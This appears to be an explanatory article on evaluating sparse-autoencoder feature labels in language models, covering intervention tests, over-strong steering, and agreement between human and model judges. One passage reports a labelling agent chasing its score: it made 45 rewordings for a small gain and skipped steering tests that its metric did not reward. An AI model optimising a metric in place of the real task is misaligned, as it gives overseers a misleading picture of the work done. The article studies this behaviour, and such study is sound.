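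The model may be unable to do the task, in which case intervening on the feature can't make its answers wrong, because they already are. For example, GPT-2 represents days and months in a circle, but *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) reports that the model can't usefully answer prompts like "Two days from Monday is". The model may also be able to answer a prompt without using the concept, such as when the answer appears earlier in the text.

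Other features may carry the same information. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) suppressed three features of a small Qwen model one at a time, and the model still wrote normal recipes and repair instructions. When they suppressed all three together, 7 of 72 texts filled up with placeholders. Suppressing all three pushed the activations almost twice as far as suppressing any one, but random pushes that distorted the activations equally had this effect in only 6 of 2,400 texts.

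Later parts of the network can also hide a feature's effect. When researchers remove one component, they often see others apparently compensate, which they call self-repair. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that much of this apparent compensation is opposition that was already present before the removal. On a true-or-false task in four models, they found many later neurons that push against the signal in proportion to its strength. If a feature adds 1.0 to the score of the right answer and such neurons subtract 0.6, removing the feature also removes their opposition, so the score falls by only 0.4.

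Finally, the change may have been too small or in the wrong direction. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes a steering test that measured an effect of exactly 0.0 because the direction had the wrong sign and a later step cut off negative values. Ahmad and colleagues offer a useful scale for the size of a change. If a feature has value $a$ on one prompt and $a'$ on a matched prompt with the opposite answer, then setting it to $v$ is a dose of

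$$\lambda = \frac{2v - a - a'}{a - a'}$$

The dose is 1 when the feature is unchanged and −1 when it takes its value from the other prompt. Setting a feature to zero gives a dose of −1, a full swap, if the feature is 8 on dates and 0 on fractions, but a dose of −7 if it is 8 on one year and 6 on another. In the experiments, the response was close to a straight line between 1 and −1 and levelled off beyond that.

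Even a small effect is informative if the controls are good. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) reports that removing five selected features lowered accuracy on one task to 95.7%. Removing five other features that were about as active left accuracy at 98.3% on average, with a standard deviation of 0.4 points, so the selected features almost certainly contributed to accuracy on the task.

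### When the change is too large

Intervening more strongly on a feature makes its effect easier to see, but may put the model in a state that no text would produce. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that common interventions routinely do this, and note that some experiments multiply a feature's value by as much as 15. Much of the resulting distortion is harmless because later layers don't respond to it. The danger is that it activates a pathway that the model never normally uses but that happens to give the expected answer.

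Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested how easily an intervention can succeed through the wrong mechanism by adding hidden pathways to four language models. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt until an intervention set them off. Methods that search for the most effective direction to change readily found them. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", when individual neurons carried visible signs of the pathway, 81–100% of one such method's successes depended mainly on the hidden pathways. Measuring how far the changed activations were from natural ones did not reliably identify these cases.

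In the unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions showed signs of the problem. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% of successful interventions on a grammar task showed them, but only when the search was barred from the directions known to carry the relevant information. Setting one feature to a value it takes on real text is a much milder intervention than such a search, so the risk is probably lower. Liu and Chen also propose holding later neurons within their usual range and measuring how much of the effect remains. This check works well when individual neurons leave that range but is less reliable when only their combination is unusual.

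Strong steering can also change what a feature appears to mean. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen studied a Qwen feature whose top examples contained statements like "as an AI". Without steering, 87.5% of the model's answers to questions about its identity included such a disclaimer. With strong amplification, none did. At an intermediate strength, the model spoke like a contemplative philosopher, though only a minority of those answers were fully coherent. Steering a similar feature in Gemma made the model switch to a collective "we" while the text stayed coherent. Someone who tried only one strength could have confirmed or rejected the original label, depending on the strength. It also helps to read the steered text, because some outputs passed standard repetition checks even though their vocabulary was only a third as varied as normal.

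### A test for the date feature

The invented feature fires on most kinds of date, so its value probably says little about which date it is. A better task than date arithmetic is one where the model has to decide whether something is a date at all. The string "3/14" is suitable because it can be a date or a fraction:

- "The rent is due on 3/14. Here 3/14 is a" should continue with "date".
- "The probability is 3/14. Here 3/14 is a" should continue with "fraction".

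The researcher writes about 100 such pairs, varying the strings and wording, and keeps those where the model answers correctly and the feature fires only in the date version. In each date prompt, the researcher lowers the feature's activation on the tokens of the string (such as "3/14") and on all later tokens, and leaves the other activations alone. The researcher measures the log-odds of "date" against "fraction", which can change even when the model's answer doesn't.

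| Change to the date prompts | Log-odds of "date" over "fraction" (invented) |
|---|---|
| None | 4.0 |
| Date feature at half its value | 3.6 |
| Date feature at zero | 3.2 |
| An unrelated, equally active feature at zero | 3.9 |
| Date feature and four similar features at zero | 0.5 |

In these invented results, setting the feature to zero lowers the odds of "date" from about 55 to 1 to about 25 to 1. The model would still answer correctly, so someone who looked only at its answers would report no effect. The effect is eight times that of the unrelated feature and grows in proportion to the change, which is good evidence that the model uses the feature here. The other four features also contribute, so the result wouldn't support calling this *the* feature the model uses to recognise dates.

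The reverse test is to set the feature in the fraction prompts to the value it usually has for dates, which should make "date" more likely. The same changes should have little effect on prompts that don't involve dates, such as questions about capital cities.

The feature also fires on verse numbers, so these need a separate test. The researcher could set the feature to zero in "She read John 3:16 aloud. Here 3:16 is a" and measure how the probability of "verse" changes relative to that of "date". If it falls, the feature helps the model recognise verses, and "dates" is too narrow a description of how the model uses the feature. If it rises, the feature was pushing the model towards "date" even here, so the label "dates" describes the feature's effect better than it describes when the feature fires.

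## Where human judgments and model scores disagree

In a small 2026 study of one SAE for Gemma 2 2B, Parkhamchuk and Payne found that a label can score well with a model judge and still fail when a person examines it. They also found that an expert's carefully written label can score badly.

### An audit of 50 automatic labels

They began with Delphi, EleutherAI's software for labelling features and scoring the labels by detection and fuzzing. Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model, was both explainer and judge. Parkhamchuk and Payne then examined the labels of the first 50 features by hand. To pass, a label had to cover most of the feature's activations, take one or two short sentences, hold up on edge cases and weak activations, have clear boundaries, and mention any clear effect on the model's output. Of the 50 labels, 19 (38%) failed:

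| Fault | Labels | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Too broad or too narrow | 7 | Long lists of tokens that missed a pattern involving paragraph breaks |
| Described the input of a feature better explained by its output | 7 | A feature that anticipates words related to applications |
| Factually wrong | 2 | "Short substrings", for a feature that fires on tokens ending in "u" |
| Unclear or too long | 3 | 89 words about weekdays and times, for a feature about times in formal event announcements |

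A feature's index number is arbitrary, so the first 50 features are about as good as a random sample, and the 95% interval for the failure rate is 26% to 52%. But the rate also depends on the criteria, which the two researchers wrote and applied themselves. Of the 19 labels that failed, ten did so because they left out an effect or were hard to read, and some of these may still correctly describe when the feature fires. Only the other nine (18% of the 50) clearly failed as descriptions of the input.

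Next, experienced interpretability researchers wrote labels for 27 features, aiming to meet the same five criteria. They could test their own prompts and steer the model. Parkhamchuk and Payne also built an agent, a language model that could run similar tests before choosing a label.

| Who wrote the label | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% | 67.6% |
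| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% | 81.6% |
| Delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% | 83.8% |

(The post's summary compares the experts' 58% with 82% and 84%, but those two figures are averages over all three scores.)

The experts' label came first for only one of the 27 features. If the three kinds of label were equally good, the experts' label would come first about nine times, and there would be about a 0.03% chance of it coming first at most once. So the gap is very unlikely to be luck, but it could be specific to this judge or to this one layer of one model.

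### Three possible explanations

The experts' labels may really have been worse, the judge may have been unable to apply careful labels, or the features may have no clean description.

For at least one feature, the judge misapplied the expert's label. Delphi's label, "The phrase 'so far'", scored 97.5% on detection. The expert wrote that the feature fires on the first word of "so far" or "thus far" and on the "to" of "to date", and that label scored 59%. Any text that contains "so far" fits both labels, so a judge who applied them correctly to the same texts would accept at least 95% of the firing texts under either one. The expert's label could then score 59% only if it also fitted more than three quarters of the texts where the feature didn't fire, and "thus far" and "to date" are nowhere near that common. A text search for the three phrases would have scored the expert's label far higher.

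Other cases are less clear. An expert's label about grammatical words used in nonstandard ways scored 30.5%. An uninformative label would score about 50%, so the judge was matching the label to texts where the feature was silent more often than to texts where it fired. Parkhamchuk and Payne report that this label held up in manual tests, but no independent person checked it. For the feature that anticipates words related to applications, the expert's label described the feature's effect and scored 55%, while Delphi's label described the input and scored 85.5%. Here the test is probably the problem, because detection measures how well a label predicts when a feature fires, not how well it describes the feature's effect.

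The embedding scores, which don't require a judge to interpret the label, were almost equal. This suggests that the experts identified the right subject matter, although a label can get a high embedding score just by resembling the texts.

Parkhamchuk and Payne lean towards the third explanation and call their results weak evidence that the quality of the SAE limits the scores. They point out that scores fell as activation spread over more tokens. The best labels averaged 91.6% for five features with at least half of their total activation on a single token, and 76.7% for five features where no token accounted for even a tenth. The agent's and Delphi's scores also had a correlation of 0.81, so the same features tended to be hard for both.

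That may well explain why some features score lower than others, but it can't explain the gap between two labels for the same feature. If these features had no clean description, Delphi's labels should have scored badly too. There is also some evidence against a firm limit on how well features can be labeled. *Automated interpretability and feature discovery in language models with agents* reports that an agent that tested competing hypotheses improved on one-shot labels for features in Gemma 2 models. *Multi-shot AutoInterp* suggests that some features seem uninterpretable only because researchers ask for an explanation once and don't let the explainer experiment.

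Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent may have failed to improve because it pursued the score. In one run it tried 45 rewordings, gained two percentage points, and investigated no further. It seldom used its steering tool, since describing a feature's effects doesn't raise detection or fuzzing scores. A simple script that tried several strategies and kept the highest-scoring label beat both the agent and Delphi.

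The judge's trouble with qualified labels looks like the best explanation for much of the gap, but only the "so far" example shows it directly.

### An experiment to tell them apart

The obvious test is to have people apply both sets of labels to the same texts, without knowing who wrote them. A third group would see no label, only examples of texts on which the feature fires. Each explanation predicts a different result:

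| Main cause of the gap | People using experts' labels | People using Delphi's labels | People using examples only |
|---|---|---|---|
| The experts' labels are worse | Low | High | High |
| The judge misreads careful labels | High | The same or lower | High |
| The features have no clean description | Low | Low | Low |

The texts should include weak activations and near misses. With 27 features, two labels each, 40 texts per label and three raters per text, comparing the labels would take about 36 hours of rating at 20 seconds a text. If the difference between the two labels had a standard deviation of 20 points across features, its average would have a standard error of about 4 points, which is small compared with the 27-point gap on detection.

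Repeating the scoring with a stronger model would be cheaper. A sharp rise in the experts' scores would settle much of the question, but without one it would stay open, because better models can make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared models with human raters on grading tasks. The vendor of Jev, one of the judges, warns that it may read scope and negation literally. Language models told to pay attention to both still repeated nearly all of Jev's confident errors, even at high effort. The study couldn't establish whether literal reading caused the errors.

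### How often people and models agree

Other comparisons have mostly found good agreement, at least on simple questions. For *C²R* (2026), three people repeated the work of the explainer and the judge on 30 features. Their answers matched those of GPT-5-mini 97.3% of the time, but the resulting scores correlated at only 0.74. Raw agreement can be high simply because most texts are easy. For example, *SAEBench* (2025) scores each label on 14 texts, ten of them random. Two judges who rejected every random text would agree on 71% of the texts even if they disagreed on the other four.

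In *From Input to Output* (2026), two annotators rated interpretations of 40 features, and their ratings had rank correlations of 0.81 and 0.78 with the system's scores. Gur-Arieh and colleagues had three graduate students match output labels for 100 features to steered text. A statistical test supported using the model judge in place of an annotator, though the test included a margin of 0.15 in the model's favour.

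Agreement was much lower on whether to keep a feature at all. For *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs* (2026), three psychologists and a Qwen model each decided which of 723 candidate features were valid. The model kept 286 and the psychologists kept 138, with 103 in common. The model kept 75% of the features that the psychologists accepted, but the psychologists rejected 64% of the ones it kept.

A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

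$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if both sides answered at random but said "yes" as often as they actually did. The model and the psychologists agreed on 70% of the candidates, but chance alone would give 56%, so $\kappa$ is only 0.31.

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Map Brain-LLM Alignment onto Cortical Semantic Topography*, compared SAE features with brain activity. GPT-4 sorted the features into five types: semantic, syntactic, lexical, prediction and other. Two graduate students checked 500 of them, with a $\kappa$ of 0.81. According to the text, they relabelled 11% of the features that GPT-4 had called semantic, but the paper's table for one layer of GPT-2 XL shows 18%, half of which moved to "other". The same table implies a $\kappa$ of about 0.73 between GPT-4 and the students. Because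 these categories are broad, agreement that a feature is semantic is little evidence that a label such as "dates" fits it.

### Errors that explainer and judge share

In the same brain study, Claude 3 Opus also sorted 200 of the features. It agreed with GPT-4 at least as well as the students did in all five categories. For semantic features, $\kappa$ was 0.87 between the two models and 0.78 between GPT-4 and the students. The models may share a blind spot, which the researchers acknowledge their checks can't rule out, so agreement between models is weaker evidence than it looks.

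*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that model judges overrated models that were less accurate than themselves, because a judge accepts a wrong answer when it would have made the same mistake. The judges also underrated models that were more accurate.

Detection checks the judge's answers against the feature's real activations, which helps, but the explainer and judge can still share an unusual reading of the label. In the invented example, suppose both take "dates" to include Bible verse numbers. The judge then accepts 165 of the 180 snippets where the feature fires and only 85 of the 9,820 where it doesn't, so the detection score is 0.95. Someone who reads "dates" in the ordinary way would get 0.83. The label predicts the activations well only for readers who interpret the word as the models do.

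Adding more model judges helps less than one might expect. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten model judges. A standard formula converts $n$ judges with average error correlation $r$ into an equivalent number of independent ones:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\,r}$$

Ten judges provide about as much information as 3.5 independent judges, and adding more judges of the same kind would never raise that number above about 4.8. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted answers to estimate how accurate the judges are and which mistakes they share. For a feature label, the trusted answers could be people's decisions on 50 to 100 texts.

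*DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses agreement among three explainers and three scores as a sign of reliability but leaves the final decision to a person. The software helps the user distinguish labels that missed a pattern from features that have no coherent pattern. This distinction is directly relevant to the dispute over the experts' labels.

People make plenty of mistakes too. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, measured an error rate of 13% among crowd workers who were looking for clear concepts, such as lizards, in photographs. For rare concepts that is a serious problem. If a share $\beta$ of texts fit the label, and raters make independent errors at rate $\eta$, the chance that a text really fits when all $m$ raters say it does is

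$$\frac{(1-\eta)^m\,\beta}{(1-\eta)^m\,\beta + \eta^m\,(1-\beta)}$$

In the invented collection, 2% of snippets contain a date. If raters have an error rate of 13%, a snippet that one rater marks as containing a date has a 12% chance of containing one. If two raters mark it, the chance is 48%, and if three do, it is 86%. The figures for two and three raters assume that their errors are independent, which is unlikely for borderline cases such as "last Tuesday".

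Oikarinen and colleagues estimated that having three people check every image in their collection would cost about $600 per label. They cut this to $0.72 by showing raters the most informative images and combining the ratings with a formula like the one above. They report that human and automatic scores ranked the labelling methods in a stable order. However, an automatic model helped choose the images and, in one analysis, supplied the starting probabilities. Without those probabilities, one method moved from third to second on one of the two vision models. They also warn that crowd workers may favour simple descriptions over ones that require expertise, so a crowd could repeat the judge's mistake with the experts' labels.

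### Can language models replace raters in norming?

Language models can often predict people's average ratings of words. *Can large language models help augment English psycholinguistic datasets?* found that GPT-4 matched or beat human annotators on five of six datasets. In *Crowdsourced and AI-generated age-of-acquisition (AoA) norms for vocabulary in print*, GPT-4o's word familiarity ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.72 to 0.87, about as strongly as human datasets correlated with each other.

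Agreement between models and people is less predictable for typicality. *The impact of ChatGPT on human data collection* (Heyman and Heyman, 2023) compared ratings from GPT-3.5 with published norms. In the data from Dutch speakers, the correlation averaged 0.58 but ranged from 0.19 for birds to 0.92 for musical instruments. Newer models may do better, but a good result for one category doesn't guarantee the same for another.

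In *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox*, Conde, Grandury and colleagues (2026) advise against publishing model-generated norms unless the researchers have validated the procedure against human ratings. They recommend collecting new ratings for this, because a model may have seen published ones, such as Rosch's 1975 bird ratings, in training. They also recommend looking for systematic errors, since GPT-4 overrated the similarity of opposites.

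Replacing people is even harder when the aim is to measure disagreement. A researcher could ask a model to name a feature 30 times and calculate name agreement from the answers. But Conde and colleagues point out that one model answer may resemble an average of several people's answers more than one person's answer, and that nobody knows whether models can reproduce individual differences. One model's 30 answers could therefore agree closely even if 30 people would disagree about the name.

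Work on property norms offers a better division of labour, in which people list an object's properties and a model checks them. In *Semantic features of object concepts generated with GPT-3*, Hansen (2022) had GPT-3 list properties for 1,854 objects, and the lists rivalled human norms in predicting similarity. But *Human-machine cooperation for semantic feature listing* (2023) describes norms written by models alone as considerably less accurate than human ones. *Semantic Feature Verification in FLAN-T5* (2023) used a model to check properties that people had listed, and the checked norms better explained how similar people find distantly related things.

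Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues did this on a larger scale in *AI-enhanced semantic feature norms for 786 concepts*. Fifty people listed properties, and two models then decided which of about 8,200 properties were true of each concept. This raised the average from about 20 properties per concept to about 700. In a separate test, 31 students chose which of two things was more similar to a third when the original and expanded norms made opposite predictions. Their majority choice matched the expanded norms 86.2% of the time.

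To choose the models, Suresh and colleagues had 556 people judge 10,545 pairs of a concept and a property. People disagreed on about 40% of the pairs, so the researchers tested the models only on the 6,122 where everyone agreed. The best procedure had a $d'$ above 3. This statistic measures how well a judge separates true from false, and a value of 3 could mean accepting 93% of true pairs and 7% of false ones. That is very good, but the test left out borderline cases. A model judge with the same ability would be reliable on a clear date such as "March 14, 2021", but we wouldn't know how well it judged "last Tuesday".

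For feature labels, this suggests that people should propose the names and settle borderline cases, and that a model can then apply the resulting rule to thousands of texts. A typicality study of one feature needs so few ratings that there is little reason to replace people with a model. Conde and colleagues estimate that people give about 1,000 ratings an hour and that 10 to 15 raters are usually enough for reliable averages. If 15 people each rate 40 date expressions, they give 600 ratings, which takes about 36 minutes of work in total.

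### Choosing methods by cost and error

The table below uses the scoring prices from *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. The cost estimates for naming and typicality assume that people take 20 seconds to read a text and earn $12 an hour, the rate Suresh and colleagues paid for listing properties. For naming, 30 people read 12 texts each, and three others apply the name to 272 texts.

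| Method | What it detects | What it misses | Cost per feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding score | Labels about the wrong topic | Which tokens matter | $0.0005 |
| Detection or fuzzing | Labels that don't predict firing | Low sensitivity, effects, and the merits of labels the judge misreads | $0.006 to $0.007 |
| Simulation | Wrong tokens or strengths | Faults at weak activations, if most firing texts are top examples | $0.036 |
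| Agent that tests its labels | Some labels that are too broad or too narrow | Whatever its score doesn't reward | $0.39 to $1.70 |
| Crowd workers applying a label | Words that people and models read differently | Faults that take expertise to see | $0.72 (images) |
| Typicality ratings from 30 people | Whether activation follows the concept's grading | False alarms outside the category | About $14 |
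| Naming, then applying the name | Rival names, second meanings, vague words | Effects, and patterns with no everyday name | About $80 |
| Intervention | Whether the model uses the feature | What makes the feature fire | Little compute, but hours of a researcher's time |

The intruder test, on which Paulo and Belrose found that good models rank features much as people do, needs no label and can run before any of these. For an SAE with 16,384 features, detection would cost about $96, while having people name every feature would cost about $1.3 million. Naming ten features would cost about $800. A sensible order is therefore:

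1. Score every label by detection, averaging several draws of texts because single small tests are unstable.
2. Test the promising features on near misses, weak activations and texts that fit the label, with a judge from a different company than the explainer.
3. For the few features on which a conclusion depends, have people name the feature and a second group apply the name.
4. If the conclusion is about what the model does, intervene on those features as well.

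People should also look at a random sample of the features rejected based on model scores. In the psychologists' study, the model rejected 437 candidates, but the psychologists considered 35 of them valid. A random sample of 50 rejects would contain about four of these, enough to show that the screen was discarding good features. The same check would let people reconsider a careful label like the one for "so far".
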